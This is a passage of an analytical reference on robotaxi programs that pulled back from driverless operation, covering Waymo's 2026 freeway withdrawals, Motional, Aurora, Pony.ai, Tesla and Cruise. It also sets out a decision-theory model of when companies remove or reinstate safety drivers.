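Motional was only a few months behind its rivals in Las Vegas. Zoox began charging for rides there in August 2026 and Waymo in September, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Motional is much further behind nationally, since Waymo already operates in 15 American cities. The day after the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, compared Hyundai with Tesla and Chinese carmakers and conceded that "it is true that we are lagging behind", as reported by Nam (2026) in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*. He blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers and expects to catch up in about two years.

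### Why one owner stayed

Ford and Hyundai both thought large driverless fleets were years away, and each had a partner that was less committed or whose commitment depended on its own. Argo had removed the drivers from some of its cars before its owners left, while Motional still paid for a driver on every commercial ride. If removing drivers kept owners interested, Argo should have been more likely than Motional to keep its funding.

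The two carmakers differed in what they could do with the software. Hyundai builds the robotaxi on its own assembly line, and Motional shares data with Hyundai's driver-assistance teams, so Hyundai gets some benefit even if the taxis never make money. Ford decided it could get that benefit more cheaply by closing Argo and hiring some of its engineers. The sums also differed, with Farley talking about billions more for Argo and Hyundai keeping Motional going in 2024 with $475 million.

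Motional also found it easy to step back. It had no driverless service to suspend and hardly any revenue to lose, and no regulator had ordered it to stop. This only weakly supports the idea that companies retreat sooner when retreating costs them little, because Motional stepped back to save money, and nobody has reported a known hazard that its managers had to weigh against the cost of stopping. The harder case is a company like Cruise in October 2023, where caution conflicted with saving money.

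Motional went 22 months without paying riders, longer than the 13-month gap that did Cruise so much harm. But Motional had first cut its staff to about 825 through layoffs. If each employee cost a guessed $250,000 a year, Motional spent around $380 million over those 22 months, less than a fifth of what Cruise spent in its 13.

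## Programs that put people back and carried on

Motional is one of several programs that scaled back and are still running. Waymo is the best documented of them. It restricted its driverless cars on freeways twice in the spring of 2026 and had to do so again in November, while its service on other roads kept growing. It has not put safety drivers back into its paid rides, but it now drives on freeways only in tests, with a specialist at the wheel.

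### Waymo leaves the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). It later added them in Miami and Austin.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The next day Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to planned closures. Waymo described these events in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

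On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee met the following day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

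Two days later, Waymo announced that it had stopped rides on all U.S. freeways, as Tolomia reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026). Riders in San Francisco could no longer take a freeway to the airport for the holiday weekend. That same week, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of storms, according to SFist (2026). Its cars had been driving into flooded streets, a fault that had led to a recall two weeks earlier.

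Waymo took longer to decide on the construction-zone recall than on the restriction. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June, chose to recall on 8 June and filed the notice on 17 June. The recall covered all 3,871 automated driving systems that could drive on freeways without a person aboard. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, and it doesn't have to take a car off the road. Waymo owns all the cars and fixed them by changing their software.

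The new software was supposed to make cars better at recognising construction zones, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow a car down if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it warned cars about planned closures and let remote assistance staff do more for a car that had driven into one.

Waymo told the regulator that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, five weeks after the restriction. Press reports, including Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (29 July 2026), put the return a month later. The likeliest explanation is that Waymo started with a few cars or with its own staff and admitted the public in late July.

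### California's order

Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) that at least eight more Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. California's DMV describes three cars entering a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These may be the same three cars, in which case they entered the closure the day before the update.

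On 6 November another Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back everyone behind them, usually so someone can clear the road ahead. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. It barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway, but let the taxi service continue on other roads. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier restrictions and fixes had failed to prevent the new incidents. Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis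 on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued tests with specialists.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. They covered Waymo's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Neither Waymo nor the DMV had set a date for a return.

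### Whether Waymo stepped back early or late

| First known entry | Freeway restriction | Days between | Cars known to have entered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 20 April or soon after | At least 9 | 6 | Waymo |
| 18 May | 19 May | 1 | 7 | Waymo |
| About 1 October | 11 November | About 41 | 8 to 11 | California |

In May, Waymo's committee acted within a day, although no one had been hurt. The company later said it had restricted its freeway driving voluntarily (Quartz, 2026). Cruise kept driving for three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along the street. Its founder and its chief operating officer decided themselves not to ground the cars, whereas Waymo left the decision to a committee that already existed for that purpose. Waymo's filing doesn't give the committee members' names or job titles, so outsiders can't tell how much say the company's business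 managers had.

April is harder to judge. The committee may not have known about the first car for several days, since a car that passes through a work zone without hitting anything leaves little evidence. After six cars had driven through work zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving, but it relied on better handling of planned closures and had cars back on freeways by 18 May, a month before it began installing new software. That was probably too soon, although the May entries had a partly different cause, so a fix for the Phoenix problem might not have prevented them.

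By autumn, Waymo was late to act. It had recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and between eight and 11 in a similar period after the software fix. Managers had little reason to think from those counts that they had solved the problem, although the fix may well have helped, since Waymo was giving more rides by then and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

Waymo had an argument for continuing. Its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, 11 entries in 37 days would be one for about every 34,000 passages, though most of those passages were presumably on ordinary streets. None of the known freeway entries caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also says its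 cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That average offers little comfort to road workers, who need every driver to stay on the other side of the cones. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan doubts that the traffic-break incident would have ended very badly but still thinks Waymo was right to leave the freeways until it understood the problem.

Waymo had more to lose by pulling back in the autumn than in May, which may have made it slower to do so. On 27 October, during the new incidents, it announced nearly 250 more square miles of service in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). A second national withdrawal in six months would have meant admitting that the June fix had not been enough, just as Waymo was asking new cities to trust it.

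No published document shows that Waymo's managers considered any of this. Another, more ordinary explanation is that seven cars having trouble in one day is obviously a single problem, while eight over five weeks can look like eight separate problems, each with its own patch.

Waymo's national pause in November also could have come sooner, since a construction closure in Phoenix is not very different from one near Burlingame. Press reports date the pause to 17 or 18 November, about a week after the order took effect in California. Waymo may have restricted some freeway driving before it told reporters, but if the reported date is right, Cruise acted faster in 2023, when it stopped everywhere two days after California suspended its permit.

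### What the withdrawals cost Waymo

Waymo grew throughout, from more than 400,000 rides a week in February to over half a million in November, when its driverless cars were already off California's freeways. In August California let it expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The state's Public Utilities Commission considered the expansion together with a new vehicle, the Ojai, in a letter of 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The spring incidents evidently didn't stop the regulators from approving more driverless service.

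Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It was also preparing an ordinary launch in Germany that would begin with mapping and with specialists at the wheel, based on the plans in Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Waymo doesn't publish its freeway revenue, so this estimate is rough. It assumes that Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, that 55.7% of those miles are paid, and that each paid mile leaves $2 after running costs, using GM's estimate of those costs. If riders gave up a tenth of the paid miles because trips without freeways were too slow, Waymo would lose about $450,000 a week, or $4.5 million over the ten weeks from the May announcement to the return in late July. Parking the entire fleet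 would cost about $4.5 million every week.

The true loss could be higher, because a trip on slower streets also keeps the car busy for longer. It could be much lower if most riders put up with the delay. Either way, it is tiny for Alphabet, so lost fares can't explain why Waymo waited in October. If concern about the consequences held Waymo back at all, it was more likely concern about embarrassment or the risk to its expansion.

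Waymo could have offered freeway rides with a safety driver, and by the formula used earlier, this would have been cheaper than supervised driving in town. A car averaging 40 miles per hour covers more than three times as many miles for each hour of wages, so a driver adds about $1.48 per paid mile instead of $4.92. But rides seldom start or end on a freeway, so the driver would also have to sit through the streets at both ends, where the car doesn't need one, and Waymo would need drivers waiting in the right cars. Taking riders by surface streets avoids both problems and lets the specialists spend their hours testing the fix.

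In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on other roads in the state. Cruise never had that option in San Francisco, where the DMV suspended its entire driverless service. An operator facing a narrow order loses less by admitting a fault, although Waymo did not leave California's freeways a second time until the DMV ordered it to.

### Waymo in 2018, Aurora, Pony.ai and Tesla

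Waymo had been through a milder version of this before. It began testing without drivers in Phoenix in 2017, and in October 2018 it received California's first permit for driverless testing, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). When it launched a paid taxi service around Phoenix that December, it put trained drivers at the wheel. Waymo had tested driverless cars with a small group and was now inviting paying strangers, so it was starting a new operation cautiously, though people who had read about empty driver's seats for a year could easily see this as a retreat.

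Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix 22 months later, in October 2020. That spring, it had raised $3 billion in its first funding round with outside investors, who were apparently willing to wait for it to remove the safety drivers.

Aurora's case comes closer to reinstatement. It began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the driver's seat at the end of April 2025. Less than three weeks later, it agreed to put an observer there at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks and was concerned about prototype parts in them. Aurora said it was confident that it didn't need the observer for safety and that its software would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over in an emergency.

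By that account, the observer isn't a safety driver, since the job doesn't include taking control. An observer costs about as much, though, so a trucking customer hoping to save a driver's wages still can't. Aurora kept hauling freight and opened more routes, and it planned to remove the observer by switching to trucks from another manufacturer. The reversal did only modest damage because Aurora had few trucks and, unlike a company whose own software had caused the retreat, could tell investors that the request concerned the vehicle, not the software.

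Pony.ai put safety drivers back in its cars but still lost permission to test in California, though not elsewhere. In late 2021 the state suspended its permit to test without drivers after one of its cars hit a road divider in Fremont. For the next six months it could test in the state only with safety drivers. In May 2022 the California Department of Motor Vehicles revoked its permit for that testing too, because of problems with the safety drivers' own driving records.

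By then Pony.ai's business was mostly in China, where it kept expanding, reaching nearly 2,000 robotaxis by mid-2026. In California it had only a small test fleet and no paying riders. Its case therefore shows only that a company can survive losing a testing ground, a much smaller loss than Cruise's in San Francisco.

Tesla has not clearly reversed, although one of its changes looks like a step back. It launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car. When it extended the service to freeways that September, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat for those trips. Someone in the passenger seat can do less on these faster roads. Tesla started running a few cars without monitors in January 2026, and by August it had an unsupervised service in Austin. Its history is closer to Motional's second launch than to Cruise's,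 since Tesla used monitors from the first day.

### The programs side by side

| Program | What changed | Who decided | How long | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023–24 | Stopped driverless service, then returned with safety drivers | California, then Cruise | Never driverless again | Owner stopped funding it |
| Uber ATG, 2018 | Paused tests, then added a second operator | Uber | Two operators until the sale | Sold |
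| Argo AI, 2022 | No return of drivers | – | – | Closed |
| Motional, 2024 | Paused a supervised service | Motional | 22 months | Running, driverless |
| Waymo, 2018 | Began paid service with drivers after driverless tests | Waymo | 22 months | Running, driverless |
| Waymo, 2026 | Left freeways, except for supervised tests | Waymo in spring, California in November | 5 to 10 weeks, then open-ended | Running on other roads |
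| Aurora, 2025 | Put an observer in the driver's seat | Paccar, the truck maker | Open-ended when it began | Running |
| Pony.ai, 2021–22 | Lost driverless testing in California, then supervised testing | California | Six months between the two | Running, mainly in China |
| Tesla, 2025–26 | Began with monitors | Tesla | About 14 months | Running, unsupervised |

The table covers eight programs, with Waymo listed twice. Three ended and five are still running. Four programs switched from driverless operation to driving with a person in the front, at least on some roads: Cruise, Waymo in 2026, Aurora and Pony.ai. Of these, only Cruise ended. Of the other four, Uber ATG and Argo AI ended, while Motional and Tesla continued.

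These eight programs are not reliable evidence of whether reinstating drivers makes a program more likely to end, because the result depends on what counts as reinstatement. On the count above, programs that put people back were half as likely to end as programs that didn't. A stricter definition could fairly exclude Aurora, whose observer doesn't take control; Waymo, whose paying riders never saw a safety driver; and Pony.ai, which was only testing. Cruise is then the only program that reinstated drivers after running a driverless service, and it ended, as did two of the other seven. On this stricter count, programs that reinstated drivers were three and a half times as likely to end as those that didn't.

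### Why the table gives no reliable rate

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, four cases would be too few to give a reliable rate. One of the four programs ended, which is a rate of 25%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. Adding two or three more programs would narrow it only slightly.

The events that count as stepping back also vary widely, from putting an observer in a handful of trucks to closing a four-city taxi service. Argo AI's closure of its Washington operation in July 2022, which was meant to save money, could count too. The table leaves it out but includes Motional's pause, which was also about money, and any rule that separates the two is a little arbitrary.

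Some reversals never reach the public, and Waymo's April restriction might have been one of them. It appears in a federal filing two months later, where Waymo had to explain it only because more cars drove into construction zones in May. If the April measures had worked, outsiders might never have known that Waymo had taken its driverless cars off some freeways and put them back. An operator that seats a specialist in a few cars for a week while it checks a new software version has even less reason to announce it. The press is more likely to cover reversals that follow a crash or a regulator's order, so a list built from the news probably makes reversals look more dangerous for a program than they are.

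Whether a program counts as a success also depends on when it is assessed. Uber sold ATG two years after the second operators arrived, and GM gave up on Cruise seven months after its safety drivers returned. Waymo's November withdrawal is less than a month old. Six months after ATG's restart, this table would have listed it as a success because it had just attracted outside investors.

The cases aren't independent, because Waymo's growth was one of GM's reasons for ending Cruise's robotaxi program. Most of the surviving programs also reinstated safety drivers later than Cruise and Uber ATG did. By then they had better software, and their investors could see a driverless service working in other cities.

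### What the survivors have in common

An owner's financial commitment is a poor explanation for which programs survive, because it is easy to see afterwards but very hard to measure at the time. Among the survivors, Waymo has Alphabet's backing, Hyundai kept paying for Motional, and Pony.ai has raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors. But Cruise's owner, GM, was also rich and kept paying after the safety drivers returned. In the summer of 2024 it would have looked at least as committed as Hyundai. Uber ATG also attracted outside investors while it had two people in every car.

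Withdrawing from only part of the business looks more promising. Waymo left freeways but kept operating on streets, and Aurora kept hauling the same freight. A company that does this still has revenue, or at least experience on public roads, and its engineers can work on a single fault. But Motional came back after stopping its whole paid service for 22 months, and Argo AI gave up only one city in July and still closed in October. Partial withdrawal probably helps when the problem is confined to some roads. Waymo's fault was in how its cars interpreted freeway closures, so leaving freeways removed most of the danger. Cruise's software had misjudged a collision with a pedestrian and kept driving, which could have happened on any street Cruise served.

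Other markets protect a company only if it can keep operating in them. They helped Pony.ai a great deal but not Cruise, which stopped all its driverless cars, including those in states where California's order didn't apply. After October 2023, Cruise's leaders thought they had to win back the public's trust before they could resume. Motional survived without other markets, operating in one city.

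The programs that ended and those that continued differ most clearly in why they pulled back. Uber ATG did so after a death, and Cruise after a serious injury that regulators accused it of concealing. Among the programs that continued, Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody, Pony.ai's car hit a divider, Paccar was worried about truck parts, and Motional wanted to save money. This fits the earlier suggestion that a crash can both bring drivers back and end a program.

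Still, the end of two programs is weak evidence, and Argo AI closed without such a crash prompting the decision. A serious crash also doesn't always drive investors away, since Uber ATG found its outside investors after the death in Tempe.

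## Decision theory: how a costly return affects both choices

The case histories record when companies removed or reinstated drivers, but rarely the odds their managers assumed. Economists have a general theory of such choices. They developed it for investments like factories and mines, which cost money to open and additional money to close, and whose owners can't predict prices.

### Why a firm sometimes changes nothing

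Suppose a factory costs $1 million to open and $500,000 a year to run, and the interest rate is 5%. The textbook advice is to open once yearly revenue passes $550,000, which covers the running costs and the interest on the million. If closing costs $200,000, the owner of a working factory should close it once yearly revenue falls below $490,000, because the yearly loss then exceeds the $10,000 of yearly interest on the closing cost. Between the two figures, the owner should leave the factory as it is, whether open or closed.

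*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) showed that this range widens when prices move unpredictably. The owner of a closed factory should wait until revenue is well above $550,000, since a price that has just risen may fall back. The owner of an open factory should accept losses for a while after revenue falls below $490,000, since the price may recover and reopening would cost another million dollars. In Dixit's calculations, the effect was significant even when switching costs were small. Economists call this effect hysteresis, meaning that whether a firm is open depends on its history as well as today's price.

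Real firms seem to behave this way. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that they wait to invest until prices are far above their long-run costs, and then stay in business through long periods of losses. He concluded that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" when the future is uncertain. Dixit and Pindyck's later book on the theory stresses the value of waiting for better information.

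*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991) gives two conditions for the theory to apply: the firm can't get most of its money back, and it can delay investing. Removing safety drivers meets both conditions fairly well. A company can nearly always test with drivers for another six months, and if it has to put them back after a crash, it won't easily recover the permits and trust it has lost.

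The best field evidence comes from Canadian copper mines. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the mines' decisions to add capacity with the predictions of option value theory and of the simpler rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed the cost. The theory explained both the size and the timing of the investments, and the simpler rule failed the test. But mine managers can look up the price of copper daily, while robotaxi managers have to estimate for themselves whether their vehicles are ready, which leaves much more room for error.

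### A model with two thresholds

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A company is deciding whether to run without safety drivers for a year, which would save it S. There is a chance p that the system isn't ready. If so, the company suffers harm H, from crashes and what follows them, and then pays the reversal cost R to put the drivers back. On average, removal is therefore worth S − p(H + R), and the company should remove the drivers if

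p < S / (H + R)

Once the drivers are out, carrying on is worth S − pH, while stepping back costs R for certain. The company should step back if

p > (R + S) / H

The second formula assumes that nobody will later force the company to reinstate safety drivers, so it often overstates the value of continuing without them.

Let S be 5 and H be 50. If each unit is $15 million, S is close to the $76 million a year estimated earlier for safety drivers in 400 cars. With no reversal cost, both thresholds are 10%, and the company follows its latest estimate. With R at 5, it should remove drivers if the chance of being unready is below about 9%, put them back if the chance is above 20%, and otherwise leave things as they are. With R at 25, the threshold for removing drivers falls to about 7% and the threshold for putting them back rises to 60%.

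A foreseen reversal cost should delay the removal of safety drivers, but it also makes their later return less likely. The second effect is much larger. Raising the cost, R, from 5 to 25 moved the threshold for removal by about two percentage points and the threshold for return by 40. This is because a manager deciding on removal multiplies R by the small chance of incurring it, while a manager deciding on return would incur all of it immediately.

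Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found the same pattern for investment in general, where a firm is more willing to invest if it can later disinvest. A robotaxi company with an easy way back has slightly more reason to take its drivers out and much more reason to return them when something goes wrong.

To illustrate the second threshold, suppose two companies have reversal costs of 5 and 25. Each estimates a 6% chance that its system is unready, so both remove their drivers. Each then has a crash of a kind that is ten times as likely with an unready system as with a ready one. By Bayes' rule, the crash raises each company's estimate from 6% to 39%. The company with the reversal cost of 5 puts its drivers back, while the other does so only after another such crash raises its estimate to 86%.

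The second company has made no mistake by its own calculation, but much of R is a private cost. If riders move to a competitor or investors lose confidence, the company suffers a good deal and the public very little. A regulator making the same calculation for the public would use a smaller R and want the drivers back sooner, so a company can act rationally and still bring them back later than the public interest requires.

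Of the four programs, only Cruise faced both choices about a driverless service. Uber ATG faced similar choices about its second operator. Argo AI made only the first choice before it closed. Motional's paused service had always carried operators, and the company did not make the first choice for paying riders until this month. Cruise kept driving for three weeks after the October 2023 crash, as one would expect of a company with a high R, but nobody has published the odds that Vogt and West had in mind.

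### What would make a company remove drivers too early

A costly return is a reason to wait, so a company that removes its drivers too early must have some other motive or have made a mistake. One possible motive is a reward that comes with removal itself, such as a bonus or an investor's next payment. With R at 5, a reward of 10 raises the removal threshold from 9% to about 27%:

(S + 10) / (H + R) = 15 / 55

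That is higher than the 20% at which the company should reinstate the drivers. A manager who put the chance at 25% would remove the drivers, collect the reward and then, by the same reasoning, immediately want them back.

Requiring the manager to repay the reward if the drivers return lowers the removal threshold only to 23%, and it raises the step-back threshold to 40% because repayment makes stepping back more costly. Tying the reward to a good safety record over several years, with or without drivers, would be safer.

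Managers may also ignore harm that falls on other people. If others bear half the harm, the company counts H as 25, and the removal threshold rises to about 17%. The step-back threshold doubles to 40%, so the company removes drivers too early and returns them too late.

In a role-play, people in charge of a company can ignore a great deal of harm. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes the Panalba case, in which groups played the managers of a firm selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 control groups would withdraw the drug, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire called that decision irresponsible. Armstrong blamed the manager's role, and tried to change how the players saw it so that they would feel responsible to everyone the firm affected. The players had no real patients or liability, so the exact percentages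 mean little for robotaxis. But the case resembles a decision about whether to reinstate safety drivers, because the product was already on the market and withdrawing it would cost the firm money.

Underestimating the reversal cost has a similar effect to overconfidence. A manager may remove drivers believing they can always come back at a cost of 5, then discover that the cost is 25. That company removes drivers when the chance is as high as 9% and won't return them until it reaches 60%, the worse threshold from each of the two original cases. An overconfident manager who always estimates half the true chance will remove drivers when the true chance is as high as 18% and won't return them until it passes 40%.

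| Company with S = 5 and H = 50 | Remove drivers below | Step back above |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal cost | 10% | 10% |
| R = 5 | 9% | 20% |
| R = 25 | 7% | 60% |
| R = 5, reward of 10 for removal | 27% | 20% |
| R = 5, same reward, repaid if drivers return | 23% | 40% |
| R = 5, others bear half the harm | 17% | 40% |
| Expects R = 5, but it is 25 | 9% | 60% |
| R = 5, estimates half the true chance | 18% (true chance) | 40% (true chance) |

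### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists have suggested that managers might also refuse to step back because they made the original decision. In 1976, Barry Staw described this as escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action when they are responsible for it.

In Staw's experiment, participants played an executive who had to give $10 million to one of a company's two product lines. They then learned how both lines had done over five years and divided another $20 million between them. Other participants made only the second decision and were told that someone else had made the first. People gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

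In the two-threshold model, escalation works like an extra reversal cost that nobody expects beforehand. If admitting a mistake feels as bad to the manager as losing another 5, the step-back threshold rises from 20% to 30%, while the removal threshold stays at 9%. This is a bias because the manager's embarrassment isn't evidence about whether the cars are safe. Money already spent on removal shouldn't count either, since the company can't get it back. The revenue and permits it would lose by stepping back should count, because those losses are still in the future. An outside observer may not be able to tell whether a manager is defending past spending or protecting future revenue.

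The evidence for escalation is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to the line that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of checking one's first intuition made a difference.

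Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication because it might have improved people's memory of the details. For robotaxis, the justification could be the part that matters, since an executive who removes drivers has usually explained to regulators, investors and the press why the cars are ready. The replication's participants were also mostly under 27 and had nothing at stake.

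Other tests have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure for Staw's study. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered attempt, found partial support. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. Both conditions would hold for an executive whose driverless cars have just had a serious crash.

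The evidence is somewhat better for the related sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already put money or effort into it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's attachment to things they own. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. The pooled estimate could be too high if studies that found an effect were more likely to be published.

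The robotaxi histories offer little evidence that sunk costs kept owners committed. GM abandoned an investment of more than $10 billion, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. If escalation of commitment matters here, it is more likely among the managers who approved removing the safety drivers than among the owners who paid for it.

### Learning, partial withdrawals and regulators

The two-threshold model treats p as fixed while the manager decides, but testing changes it. Suppose the company could keep its drivers for another six months and would then know for certain whether the system was ready. It would give up half a year's saving, 2.5, and avoid all the harm. Removing the drivers at once is better only if

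5 − 55p > 2.5 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be below 4.8%, about half the original threshold. Real testing never gives certainty, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 4.8% and 9%. This is the value of waiting in Dixit and Pindyck's theory, and for a careful company it is a much stronger reason to delay removal than the reversal cost is.

Wanting to learn more about a fault is a weaker reason to delay reinstating safety drivers than to delay removing them. Engineers can study the same fault in supervised cars or in simulation, as Cruise could have done in October 2023, without exposing the public to it. Continuing to run the cars without drivers makes sense mainly when a fix or a decisive test is days away, or when the fault appears only without a driver.

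The model also includes only two choices, drivers in every car or in none. A company can instead withdraw from some roads, as Waymo has done with freeways. Suppose this would add 1 in reversal costs and 1 in lost savings, and would prevent 40 of the 50 units of harm. The company should then leave those roads if the chance of being unready is above 5%, compared with 20% for withdrawing entirely. A company that has prepared for a partial withdrawal therefore has much less reason to hesitate.

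Regulators can take the second choice away from the company, and a manager who expects this will act differently. Let q be the chance that, if the system proves unready, a regulator forces the company to step back, at a cost of F. The company should now step back if

p > (R + S) / (H + qF)

With R at 25 and no regulator, the threshold was 60%. If an order is certain to follow the harm and costs the same 25, the threshold falls to 40%. If the order costs 75, because the regulator grounds the whole fleet for longer, the threshold falls to 24%. A regulator that treats companies harshly for waiting can therefore make them quicker to retreat on their own.

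Punishing delay heavily works only if the regulator finds out what the cars did. A company can also reduce qF by making an order less likely, for example by saying little about a crash. Regulators therefore need their own source of information about the cars, and they need to give companies a reason to come forward, such as milder terms for those that step back before being ordered to.

The manager who decides whether to put drivers back usually isn't the owner who decides whether to keep funding the program. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied firms funding research whose outcome they can't predict. Such a firm should be slow to start, as in Dixit's model, but it may also be quick to quit, sometimes abandoning research that still has a positive expected profit. Because a robotaxi program is a research project as well as a taxi service, its managers could be slow to put drivers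 back while its owner is quick to close it, and both could be acting rationally.

### Telling patience from bias

A late return of safety drivers, by itself, is equally consistent with a stubborn company and with a rational one that had a lot to lose by reinstating them. Some other observations would distinguish the two.

It would help most if managers wrote down the chance of being unready before each removal of safety drivers, so that outsiders could later compare those estimates with what happened. A company that estimated 5% for each of 20 removals should expect to be unready about once. If it was unready six times, overconfidence would be a far better explanation than bad luck. With accurate estimates and independent removals, a result at least that bad would occur only about once in 3,000 tries.

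Knowing who made the decision would also help. Two managers with the same evidence and the same reversal cost should reach the same decision, even if only one of them approved removing the drivers. If the manager who approved the removal regularly waits longer to reinstate them, that suggests escalation. Waymo's standing safety committee could provide such a comparison, but the company hasn't published the committee's members or votes.

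A patient company should respond when its future costs change. If it loses a permit anyway, or finds a cheap way to withdraw from a few roads, it should be more willing to pull back. A manager defending an old decision might not be. Cruise's quick halt in its other cities after the California suspension looks more like a response to changed costs than escalation of commitment.

Waiting is valuable because it brings information, so a patient manager should use the time to fund tests, read incident reports and set a date to decide again. Uber ATG rarely reviewed the videos of its operators in the months after it cut the second operator from each car, so whatever its reasons for keeping to one, it was not using that time to find out whether one was enough.

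## Payments tied to driver removal, and financial pressure in other industries

In the two-threshold model, a large enough reward for removing safety drivers leads a company to remove them too early. Cruise and Tesla's chief executive have both been offered rewards for something close to removal. An investor promised Cruise $1.35 billion once its cars reached a certain stage, and Tesla's shareholders approved a share award for its chief executive that depends partly on running driverless taxis.

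The published documents on Cruise and Tesla show a financial motive for removing drivers, but they don't show that it biased the decision. Showing bias would require evidence that a company removed its drivers on weaker safety grounds than it would have accepted without the money.

### SoftBank's $1.35 billion

On 31 May 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise for 19.6% of the company, and GM agreed to add $1.1 billion. The money was supposed to pay for a commercial ride service starting in 2019, according to Fortune's *Term Sheet* (2018). The fund would pay $900 million when the deal closed. GM announced that the fund would pay the other $1.35 billion "at the time that Cruise AVs are ready for commercial deployment", subject to regulatory approval.

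On that wording, SoftBank was paying for readiness, which sounds like a safety test but depends on someone's judgment, and people later described the condition differently. In early 2022 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's interim chief executive, said SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars" and that Cruise had now "officially hit that milestone", according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. If he was right, SoftBank was paying Cruise for removing the drivers. Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank’s $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* describes the condition as putting cars into a ride-sharing business, which Cruise had not yet done that March. It started charging for rides in June.

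IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* reports that the driverless launch in San Francisco triggered SoftBank's second investment but that the fund never made it. On 18 March 2022, GM (2022) announced that it was buying the fund's stake for $2.1 billion and investing the $1.35 billion itself. SoftBank may have disputed that Cruise had met the condition, or it may have preferred a $1.2 billion profit to another large investment.

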